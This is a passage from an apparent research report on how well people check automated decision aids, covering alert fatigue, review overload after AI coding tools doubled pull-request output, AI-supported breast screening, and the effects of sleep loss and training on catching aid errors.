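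For some participants, the share of malfunctions that the automated routine caught stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse at detecting its failures than those with the variable one. When participants had only the systems to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

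People could evidently see the failures when they had nothing else to do, so the display was not too hard to read. They missed failures because they were attending to their manual tasks. The effect of accuracy on checking is less clear, because some of the people whose automated routine had constant accuracy were given one that often failed. Constant accuracy may have encouraged them to settle into a fixed way of dividing their attention, while changes in accuracy gave the others reasons to look again.

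Experience does not seem to prevent this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both experts and novices become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention. That fits the earlier finding that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

Competing tasks also limit what employers can learn by testing reviewers in a quiet room. A radiologist or programmer who catches most planted errors when checking is their only task may catch far fewer on a normal working day.

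### Too many alerts

Overloaded operators tend to leave automation unchecked, but clinicians who receive too many alerts tend to dismiss them, a pattern usually called alert fatigue. Researchers have two main explanations. Clinicians may lack the time and attention to tell useful alerts from useless ones (overload), or they may respond less to an alert the more often they see it (desensitisation).

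Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

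Clinicians who received more than the median number of reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for those below the median. After adjustment for other differences, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. About a quarter of reminders were repeats for the same patient within the same year, and each increase of five percentage points in that share was associated with a further 10% fall in acceptance.

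Simple arithmetic could explain most of the 30% fall, which makes it weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems. A clinician who acts on one reminder per visit accepts a third of them when there are three, but only a quarter when there are four. That is a 25% fall with no change in the clinician's behaviour, and it is well inside the study's confidence interval of 18% to 40%. The extra reminders may not have been worth acting on, or clinicians may have had time for only one extra job per visit.

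Ancker and colleagues found no sign that the amount of work affected how often clinicians accepted reminders. Those with more patient visits per year accepted 21.8%, and those with fewer accepted 20.6%. But visits per year mostly measure how much someone worked at these clinics, and a part-time doctor can have very rushed appointments. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so their result doesn't rule out an effect of being busy.

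Ancker and colleagues also found little support for desensitisation. Of six new reminders that they could follow over time, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. That reminder was for the flu vaccine, and the decline may be explained by more patients having already had the vaccine elsewhere late in the season. Six reminders are too few to settle the matter, though, and in an earlier trial that they cite, doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

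These acceptance rates don't show whether clinicians made the right decisions. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that someone may override an alert because it is a duplicate, because the patient is a known exception, or for a sound clinical reason. In the New York records, after clinicians overrode a reminder, they overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient. If nothing about the patient had changed, repeating the decision was reasonable.

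After adjustment, nurse practitioners accepted drug warnings more than four times as often as physicians did, although both groups accepted fewer than 1% of them. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may rely more on the warnings because they have less pharmacology training. Physicians may have used their extra knowledge to reject bad warnings, or they may have dismissed good ones, and the records don't show which.

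*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports more direct evidence that people stop reading alerts. In its survey, 81% of physicians said the number of alerts overwhelmed them, and 55% admitted to dismissing alerts unread, although 76% found alerts helpful. A physician who dismisses every alert unread rejects all the wrong ones and all the right ones, so *d* and *f* are both 100%. For overloaded operators who accept everything, both rates are zero. Both groups respond to what the system is usually like and ignore the individual case.

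The researchers then removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. The removed alerts had apparently done little good, but there was also no sign that physicians made better use of those that remained.

A fall in the override rate after irrelevant alerts are retired is easy to mistake for a change in how staff respond to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff retired such alerts. Removing half of all alerts would produce that fall if pharmacists had been overriding every alert removed, even if they treated the remaining ones as before.

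Bad timing may also explain some of the low acceptance of the New York reminders, most of which appeared when clinicians opened a patient's chart. In hospital interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at that moment because they had opened the chart for some other purpose.

Nurses face a more dangerous version with wearable monitors, like the one that UC Davis Health tried and dropped. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, counted 48 studies of alerts from such devices. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some hospitals, staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, or turned them off. The count weights small and large studies equally, so it does not measure how often these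 problems occur.

### Long, uneventful monitoring

People can also miss failures because too little is happening. The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals as they keep watching for them. In an experiment from the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Later researchers found similar declines in people monitoring semi-automated trains and industrial processes, and in people watching computer networks for intrusions.

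At first sight, this conflicts with the flight-simulator experiment, in which people whose only job was monitoring did very well. But those sessions lasted only half an hour, and a routine whose reliability changes every ten minutes has to face several malfunctions in each period. A control-room operator may wait months for one. The experiment shows that a single monitoring task is manageable for a short time when there is something to find, and gives no reason to expect the same late in a quiet night shift. (Lost sleep makes such a shift harder still, but the decline also occurs in rested people.)

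Mind wandering, which Dewis and colleagues blamed for most missed rare targets, probably caused some of these misses too. If so, giving a bored operator other work is a risky remedy. It may keep the operator awake, but it will compete with the monitoring, as the manual tasks did in the simulator.

### When output doubles and reviewers' hours do not

An example with illustrative numbers shows how a lack of time lowers the catch rate. A reviewer has six hours a day to check 40 outputs from an aid that is right 95% of the time, which leaves nine minutes for each. A proper check takes at least six minutes and catches 60% of wrong outputs, while a shorter look catches only 10%. The number of outputs then doubles to 80 a day, but the reviewer still has only six hours.

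| Ten working days | Outputs | Minutes per output checked | Catch rate | Wrong outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 9 | 60% | 8 of 20 |
| Doubled, with equal time for each | 800 | 4.5 | 10% | 36 of 40 |
| Doubled, with a random 600 checked properly | 800 | 6 | 45% | 22 of 40 |
| Doubled, with the riskiest 600 checked properly | 800 | 6 | 54% | about 18 of 40 |

The last row assumes that the reviewer can choose 600 outputs that contain 90% of the errors. In the last two rows, the reviewer approves the other 200 unread.

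A conscientious reviewer who gives every output an equal share of time does worst, because none of them gets enough. Output has doubled, but the number of missed errors has risen four and a half times. Approving a quarter of the outputs unread looks more careless but catches far more errors. If the reviewer has *T* minutes for *N* outputs, and a proper check takes *m* minutes and catches a share *d*₀ of errors, then checking as many as possible at random gives

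*d* = *d*₀ × *T*/(*Nm*)

whenever there is too little time to check everything. Here that is 0.6 × 360/480 = 0.45.

The reviewer started with three spare minutes per output, so the number of outputs could have risen by half without lowering the catch rate. A manager who raised the number gradually would see no harm at first, and might conclude that the reviewer could handle more. Real checks probably get worse more gradually than in this example as time runs short, since a four-minute check is likely to catch more than a one-minute glance.

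Skipping checks also lowers the false override rate, because reviewers can't wrongly override an output they never open. In the earlier example of the 99% system, review reduced overall accuracy, so an overloaded reviewer would reduce it less. Lack of time matters most when the aid makes many errors or when its few errors are very harmful.

### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at a software company, studied from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By the end of the study period, about 90%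 of new pull requests were labelled as AI-authored.

| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The pull requests were also typically longer.

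Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. By a rough calculation from the company-wide figures, the number of pull requests that received no human comment quadrupled.

An approval without comment may mean that a reviewer read the code and found nothing to change. But reviewers probably did not read twice as many changes, each of them longer, as carefully as before. Detailed review did not get faster either. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took at least 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers.

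Reviewers did not check AI-written code less closely than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those with the AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments.

Open-source projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024,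 before AI agents could have been responsible, and it later fell below 30%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little or no ownership of the code submitted about two-thirds of these pull requests, and theirs were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for pull requests written without AI. Projects have the most reason to check contributors who know the code least, so the lighter scrutiny is worrying unless those contributors were mostly making trivial changes.

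### What reverts can show

Thinner review did not lead to an obvious rise in faulty code at the company that He and colleagues studied. They counted reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem. Reverts per developer rose, but more slowly than all pull requests per developer, so reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the total.

This is real evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious bugs that would show up within days, and nothing had replaced them, reverts should have become more common. But the share of reverts depends on more than the quality of review. Roughly,

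revert share = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*) × *v*,

where *a* is now the share of changes that are sound when their author submits them, *d* is the share of faulty ones that review catches, and *v* is the chance that someone later notices a remaining fault and removes it with a revert. Suppose, for illustration, that better AI tools raise *a* from 90% to 95% while hurried review lowers *d* from 60% to 20%. In both cases 4% of changes are faulty and get through, so the share of reverts stays the same, although reviewers now catch a third as many of the faults they see.

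The company's automated reviewers also went from checking about a fifth of pull requests to checking most of them, and may have caught faults that people now missed. If so, *d* for the whole process could have held steady while human checking got much worse.

Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, which lowers *v*. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 usage levels, AI had multiplied bug fixes per developer by 2.6 and all pull requests per developer by 1.8. They can't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers were about five percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-labelled change than after merging other changes. They were also about five points more likely to submit a new feature, so they may just have been busier.

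Some faults take much longer than a week or two to appear. A security hole may sit unnoticed until someone exploits it, and badly organised code causes trouble only when someone has to change it. Reviewers also learn how the system works by reading their colleagues' code, and counting reverts would not measure any loss of that knowledge.

The company could have measured the catch rate directly by planting known faults in a sample of changes before and after the surge, or by having experts re-examine a random sample of approved code.

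### When a decision aid lightens the load

Decision aids can also reduce how much people have to check. The best evidence comes from a trial of AI in Swedish breast screening, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, the riskiest tenth.

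| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the 44.2% fall in readings. The final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), show that screening with AI found a larger share of the women's cancers (sensitivity) and cleared the same share of healthy women (specificity). Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it.

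The difference between the groups probably owes more to the software's scores and marks, and to the decision to keep the second reader for the riskiest examinations, than to the radiologists' lighter workload. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. If a lighter overall workload had left them fresher, they should have read better for both groups.

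The procedure also protected the radiologists' own judgment to some extent. The software hid its marks on the image until the radiologists turned them on, which they were told to do only at the end of each reading. But they could see the risk score from the start, so their first look was not fully independent. Most were also very experienced. Fourteen of the 16 had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and 11 read over 5,000 examinations a year. A clinic with newer readers, or one that shows the marks immediately, might get worse results.

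Hernström and colleagues counted readings but did not report how long they took, so the figures do not show what happened to the time saved. If the radiologists had spent as long in total on the AI group as on the other group, each reading could have lasted about 79% longer. That would improve checking only if they had been short of time before. In the illustrative example, going from four and a half minutes to eight would greatly raise the catch rate, but it would stay the same if the time went from nine minutes to sixteen.

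The extra time would also have to go to the cases where the aid is wrong. The Swedish procedure gives the most attention to examinations with high scores, where cancer is more likely. But when the software gives a low score to a woman who has cancer, only one radiologist sees her mammogram, and that radiologist has already seen the reassuring score. The trial's overall results show that this trade-off was worthwhile with this software and these readers. A less accurate aid could send the second reader to the wrong cases.

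Managers also decide whether reviewers keep the time an aid saves. A screening service with too few radiologists has good reason to use that time to clear a backlog or screen more women, and this may do more for public health than slower reading would. At the software company, AI saved developers time on writing code, and they used much of it to write more code, which left their reviewers with less time for each change. Unless the employer limits caseloads, an aid that halves the work per case can leave reviewers with twice as many cases and no extra time to catch its errors.

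## How sleep loss changes checking

Reviewers who are short of sleep may check cases poorly even when they have enough time for each one. Many of them work at night, when they may be less accurate even though the software is not. The most direct experiment on whether tired people follow wrong advice more often found that they followed it less often, but the experiment was small and its conditions were favourable.

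### Attention, habits and feedback

Sleep loss most reliably harms sustained attention, the ability to keep responding to simple events over a long period. Tired people react more slowly and sometimes lapse, responding very late or not at all. Wüst's *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function* describes a meta-analysis of 44 studies that compared a night of about four hours' sleep with a night of about eight. The short night slowed reactions and caused more lapses. Working memory, impulse control and information processing speed did not decline significantly, though fewer studies had measured these.

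Longer periods without sleep do seem to weaken control over impulses. *A meta-analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation on inhibitory control* (Choong, Byrne and colleagues, 2024) pooled 24 studies of 712 people, including some that kept people awake all night. In one common test, people press a button for most letters but must hold back when they see an X. In another, they try to cancel a response they have already begun. Sleep loss worsened performance on both by about half a standard deviation, although only seven of the studies had a randomised design. Approving the output of a reliable aid can also become a habit, and tired reviewers might find it harder to stop themselves. But these tests allow only a fraction of a second for each response, and most reviews give people more time to reconsider.

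Sleep loss often impairs simple work more than complex work. The usual explanation, described by Harrison and Horne (2000) in *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*, is that people try harder at interesting tasks, which offsets their sleepiness. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) similarly suggests that doctors who have not slept may cope better with surgery than with rote work such as reviewing laboratory tests. Approving the output of a usually reliable aid is more like reviewing laboratory tests than performing surgery.

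However, interest in a task does not protect every kind of complex thinking from sleep loss. In Harrison and Horne's marketing game, players had to promote a product while the market became steadily more crowded. After 36 hours awake, players ended up insolvent or close to it, partly because they kept repeating decisions that had worked earlier. They could still understand and reason about long written material. Harrison and Horne conclude that sleep loss spares logical, rule-based thinking but impairs people's ability to revise a plan or deal with something unexpected. A reviewer needs both kinds of thinking, because an aid's error is unexpected and the reviewer must then reason about it.

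An experiment at Washington State University, *Feedback Blunting* (2015), tested how well people adapt when the rules change. Paul Whitney and his colleagues kept 13 people awake for 62 hours while 13 others slept normally. Participants saw a series of numbers and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each. They could gradually learn which numbers to respond to because they won pretend money for correct responses and lost some for errors. The researchers then reversed the rule without warning. According to Ferguson's account for the university, *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, rested participants caught on within 8 to 16 numbers, while sleep-deprived participants had almost no success even after 40.

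Lapses of attention did not explain the failure. The sleep-deprived participants also had weaker skin responses to wins and losses, which suggests that they reacted less emotionally to the outcomes. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* offers a related explanation, comparing sleep-deprived people to patients with amnesia, who can often reason normally but have trouble connecting a choice with its result. Reviewers need to make that connection when a previously reliable aid starts to fail, perhaps after a software update. These findings may not apply to most reviewers, since few work after 62 hours awake and most have more than a second to decide.

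Sleep loss may also make decisions less consistent. *The impact of sleep loss on decision making* (2025) reanalyses earlier data and finds more random variation, or noise, in the choices of people who had lost sleep. Suppose that the reviewer in the earlier example, who catches 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 2% of right ones, forms impressions that are a quarter noisier (an illustrative figure) but keeps the same threshold for overriding. Under the usual signal detection model, the catch rate falls only to 58%, but the false override rate rises to 5%. With a system that is right 95% of the time, final accuracy falls from 0.961 to 0.931, below the 0.95 that the system achieves alone. A hospital that counted only missed errors would detect little of this decline, because most of it comes from false overrides.

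### Two predictions about tired reviewers

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, began with two rival predictions. Checking takes effort, so tired people might do less of it and rely more on the aid. Earlier experiments had found that sleep-deprived operators gathered less information while monitoring a system. On the other hand, people who know they are impaired might take more care. In support of this prediction, Reichenbach and colleagues cite two studies in which people took fewer risks after up to 36 hours without sleep. (Harrison and Horne report a card game in which sleep-deprived players kept choosing from risky packs despite heavy losses, so the evidence on risk is mixed.)

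The psychologist G. R. J. Hockey's compensatory control model can support both predictions. In this model, when stress or tiredness threatens people's performance at work, they protect their most important goal by putting in more effort and neglecting lesser goals. They still perform the main task well, but the work feels harder and they do worse on secondary tasks. Someone who measured only the main task might conclude that tiredness had done no harm.

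How tired operators behave depends on what they think their main task is, so the model alone does not predict it. Operators who think their job is to find the true fault will keep checking, but those who think it is to clear alarms, with the aid supplying the answers, may drop the checks first.

The best evidence that tired people rely more on advice comes from an experiment on human advisers. Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, asked 96 students to estimate the flight distance between pairs of European cities. About half had been awake for 24 hours. After each estimate, the students saw one by an earlier participant and could revise their own. Häusser and colleagues calculated how far each student moved towards the advice:

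weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

A weight of 0 means that the student ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the student adopted it completely.

| | Rested | Awake for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to the good adviser | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Weight given to the mediocre adviser | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Both advisers | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The students knew that the good adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 people and the mediocre one 52nd. Tired students relied more on advice overall than rested students did, but the difference was clear only for the mediocre adviser.

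The tired students' extra reliance on advice was not necessarily a mistake. Their first estimates were off by an average of 52%, compared with 46% for the rested students, so they may have had slightly more to gain from help, though the difference could be due to chance. With the good adviser, they improved more than the rested students and ended up just as accurate, but relying more on the mediocre adviser brought them no added benefit.

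### A night with a decision aid

Reichenbach and colleagues tested the two predictions with AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system. They trained 32 engineering students for four hours and tested them the next day to make sure they could find faults unaided. Each student then completed two sessions a week apart. The day session ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., and the night session ran from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after the student had been awake for more than 20 hours. Half did the day session first.

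Each session had five 40-minute blocks. The students worked alone in the first and last blocks and with an aid in the other three. Half had an aid that only diagnosed faults, and half had one that also carried out the repair once they approved it. The paper calls the second kind "AI support", where AI stands for action implementation, not artificial intelligence. The researchers warned everyone to check the aid's diagnoses.

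The aid made only one mistake, at the end of the fourth block of the second session, so 16 students encountered it during the day and 16 at night. The other figures in the table cover all 32 students in both sessions.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Average time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
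| Sleepiness rating, from 1 to 7 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Average reaction time before the session | 293 ms | 309 ms |

The tired students opened more of the readings they needed, 97% compared with 92%, which suggests that they took more care. The extra three seconds alone would not show this, because tired people do most things more slowly. In the same group's later experiment with rested students, seeing the aid fail once made about as large a difference to the share of readings opened.

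At night, the tired students caught 94% of the aid's wrong diagnoses, compared with 56% by day, and they still very rarely overrode correct ones. With the aid, students' first repair order was correct for more than 98% of faults, with no overall difference between day and night. Wrong diagnoses are easier to identify in AutoCAMS than in most work, because a student who reads the right gauges can be almost certain whether the diagnosis is correct. In radiology, for example, someone who checks a faint shadow more carefully may still be unsure.

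Most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the daytime had not opened all the readings needed to expose it. On average they opened 62% of them, while the nine who rejected the diagnosis opened them all. Those who accepted it had also checked less and less as the session went on. Sleep loss seems to have prevented this neglect. The experiment is less informative about people who open every reading without taking it in, as most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis did in one of the group's other experiments.

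### What the extra care cost

While the students took this care, they did worse on a secondary task, which was to click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute, to confirm the radio link with the cabin. By day, they responded faster when the aid was helping with faults. At night, their responses slowed as the session went on, even with the aid. They also rated the night's work as more effortful. Their other secondary task, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute, did not suffer noticeably at night. Hockey's model predicts this pattern if the students regarded accurate diagnosis as their main task.

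Students who used the more automated aid found the right repair as quickly at night as by day, whereas those who received only a diagnosis were slower at night in their first block with the aid. In the last block, after the aid was removed, students who had used the more automated version were slower to find faults at night than by day, but the others were not.

Returning to manual work slowed students more than it reduced their accuracy. They diagnosed about 96% of faults correctly in the last block, with no overall difference between day and night. The evidence that the type of aid mattered is borderline (p = 0.05 for the time to find a fault, and p < 0.09 for how long the oxygen level stayed outside its target range). But a delay can be serious when a fault does damage until someone repairs it. The night session also ended at 8 a.m., around when many night workers finish a shift.

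### How far the result reaches

The comparison of 7 errors with 1 rests on a single decision by each student. Reichenbach and colleagues report p < 0.02, but an exact test on the same counts gives about 0.04. If one more tired student had followed the wrong diagnosis, the exact test would have given about 0.11. The daytime rate of 44% may also have been high by chance. In the same researchers' later experiments, rested students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis 43% of the time in one and 20% in the other. If the true rate is 20% whether or not students have slept, 16 students would make one error or none about 14% of the time.

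The order of the sessions also complicates the result. The students who encountered the wrong diagnosis by day had all worked a night session with the aid first, and those who encountered it at night had all started by day. After a hard night with an aid that never failed, the day group might have relaxed more than they otherwise would. The increase in checking is firmer evidence because it was measured in the same 32 people by day and at night.

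The warning to check probably mattered too. Everyone received it, so it cannot explain the difference between day and night, but it may have made checking part of the main task, which tired people try hardest to keep doing well. The students were also only mildly impaired at the start, with reaction times about 5% slower than by day, and they had only one such night, whereas a nurse may have several in a row.

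In a partial replication, people tested early in the morning checked more but were no more accurate. *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, describes testing 49 people on AutoCAMS at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without keeping anyone awake overnight. The 5 a.m. group inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often, especially before the aid's first wrong diagnosis. They also took more steps to check that diagnosis than to check an earlier correct one, which the 5 p.m. group did not. But 89% of all repair attempts were correct when the diagnosis was correct and only 17% when it was wrong, and the time of day made no significant difference to accuracy.

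These participants had learned AutoCAMS in about an hour, whereas the German students had four hours of training and a test the next day. Some may have opened the right readings without knowing what they meant. Clegg and colleagues write that the extra monitoring served the early group well in diagnosis, but the benefit appeared only in how thoroughly they checked. If training explains the difference between the two experiments, tiredness may lead people to check more thoroughly, but they still need to know the subject to benefit.

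People also need something to do to stay alert. *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, by Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, reports a driving-simulator study of 60 people, half of whom had slept less than five hours. Some drove by hand, while others had nothing to do while the car drove itself. Trained observers rated half of the sleep-deprived people in the automated car as at least moderately drowsy within 25 minutes. A similar share of the sleep-deprived people driving by hand reached that level after about 40 minutes. Even rested people became drowsy in the automated car after about 35 minutes, and several people in the automated groups closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep.

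The sleep-deprived drivers took part in the evening and the others by day, so the time of day may explain some of the difference between the groups, but not why automation made both drowsier. In AutoCAMS, students faced a fault about every seven minutes and had small tasks in between. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that the students may have checked more partly to stay awake, and that this may happen only when the workload is fairly low. Extra care at night may therefore disappear in jobs with either almost nothing to do or too much.

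Another difference is that students in the flight-distance experiment could check the advice only against their own memory, which they may have trusted less after a night awake. AutoCAMS users had gauges that showed whether the advice was right. Tired people in both experiments may have been looking for support outside their own judgment. If so, they will check more when good evidence is easy to reach, and defer to the aid more when it is hard to reach. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving tired people the same aid with and without such evidence.

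### Problems the aid does not flag

In the AutoCAMS experiment, an alarm signalled exactly when the students should check, so the experiment tested only commission errors. To avoid omission errors, people have to monitor the system without prompts, which depends on sustained attention, the ability that sleep loss harms most.

Clegg and colleagues found a sign of this in a second test, in which participants steered, managed fuel, answered radio messages and watched for warning lights at once. At 5 a.m., their steering, fuel management and radio work were no worse than at 5 p.m., but they noticed only 64% of the red warning lights, compared with 85%. The decline appeared only when the steering was difficult. Earlier participants had rated watching the lights as boring and unimportant, which makes it the task people would be expected to neglect under Hockey's model. Clegg and colleagues also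 cite a meta-analysis in which sleep loss affected complex tasks less than simple ones, and had effects about three times as large during the body's natural night as during its day.

Military personnel did better in a longer test. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 people formally trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats. An aid highlighted likely targets, but missed some and marked harmless objects. The participants did one session without the aid while alert, then three with it over more than 24 hours awake. Their accuracy in detecting targets with the aid stayed stable.

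However, their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. In real searches, operators' confidence ratings influence which equipment the navy sends to investigate or destroy a suspected threat. A tired reviewer with the same problem would be less able to tell a well-founded override from a bad one, and therefore less able to judge when to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

The participants also came to trust the aid less. Smith and colleagues cannot attribute this to tiredness alone, because the longer participants were awake, the more experience they had of the aid's errors. Practice also increased with time awake, so it may have hidden a decline in detection. The participants did not search without the aid while tired, so the study cannot show how much the aid helped keep their accuracy stable.

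### Night shifts and chronic short sleep

Evidence from real night shifts suggests that people make more mistakes at night, but very little of it involves decision aids. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* cites research that found more errors in radiologists' reports at night, especially after midnight. But night shifts differ from day shifts in more than sleep, as a study of radiology trainees in Cincinnati illustrates.

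Flink, Hobohm and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of night-float shifts on cognitive function among radiology residents*, gave 23 trainees six short cognitive tests after day shifts and after night shifts. The trainees did worse after nights on two, one of quick responses and one of logical reasoning (p = 0.02 for each). With six tests, two results at that level are only moderately convincing. When Flink and colleagues adjusted for differences between the shifts, such as length and number of scans, only the decline in reasoning remained, and the trainees did better on a memory test after nights.

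The adjustment matters because the trainees read 6.6 studies an hour at night and 3.1 by day, and their night shifts were more than two hours longer. They slept only a little less, 6.0 hours compared with 6.4, so a higher error rate at night could be due more to workload than to lost sleep. The paper also contradicts itself on how sleepy the trainees felt, reporting in its results that they were sleepier on day shifts and in its discussion that they were sleepier on night shifts. Flink and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study that measured reading more directly, in which radiologists missed more abnormalities at the end of night shifts and took longer to find the ones they saw.

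None of these studies measured how night staff responded when a decision aid was wrong. There appears to be no such field study in emergency medicine or air traffic control, and no published experiment on sleep-deprived people reviewing the output of current AI systems, such as language models or coding agents. These systems can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. A tired reviewer looking for outside support might treat that explanation as evidence, although it comes from the system that made the error.

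Chronic short sleep, in which people sleep somewhat too little for weeks or months, is probably more common among reviewers than a whole night awake. It may also be harder to compensate for, because people have to notice they are impaired before they can take extra care, and someone who always sleeps five or six hours may have no recent rested day for comparison.

The available studies are only indirectly relevant, because neither involved a decision aid. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* suggests that people who are chronically short of sleep put less effort into combining feedback over time but still respond to immediate rewards. A reviewer's immediate reward is usually finishing a case, while learning that an aid fails with a certain kind of patient takes many cases. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review, describes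 an experiment in which people cheated more after a week of sleeping five or six hours a night. Cheating in a laboratory, however, differs from signing off a report unread.

A hospital that uses the same software around the clock could learn more by having experts re-examine a sample of its day and night cases without knowing when each decision was made. It would need to compare shifts with similar caseloads and record how long each reviewer had been awake.

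## Which kinds of training keep judgment sound

Better training may explain why extra checking helped the sleep-deprived students catch the aid's error in AutoCAMS but did not help the people tested at 5 a.m. Yet *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Whether this is too pessimistic depends on what people do in the training. Some courses only explain that an aid can be wrong, while in others people see the aid fail, practise without it, or find out after each case whether they were right to accept or override its advice.

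### Hearing that the aid can be wrong

Many doctors use AI tools without formal training in them. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 97.1% of graduate medical trainees had received no formal instruction in AI, although 85.5% already used it for clinical decisions, writing or research.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on large language models (the technology behind chatbots). The course covered what the models can do, how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their answers critically. The physicians then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the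 six recommendations. According to the trial's public record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

| | Correct advice on all six cases | Errors planted in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
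| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Doctors earned points on the reasoning score for the final diagnosis, plausible alternatives, findings that supported or opposed each one, and sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025).

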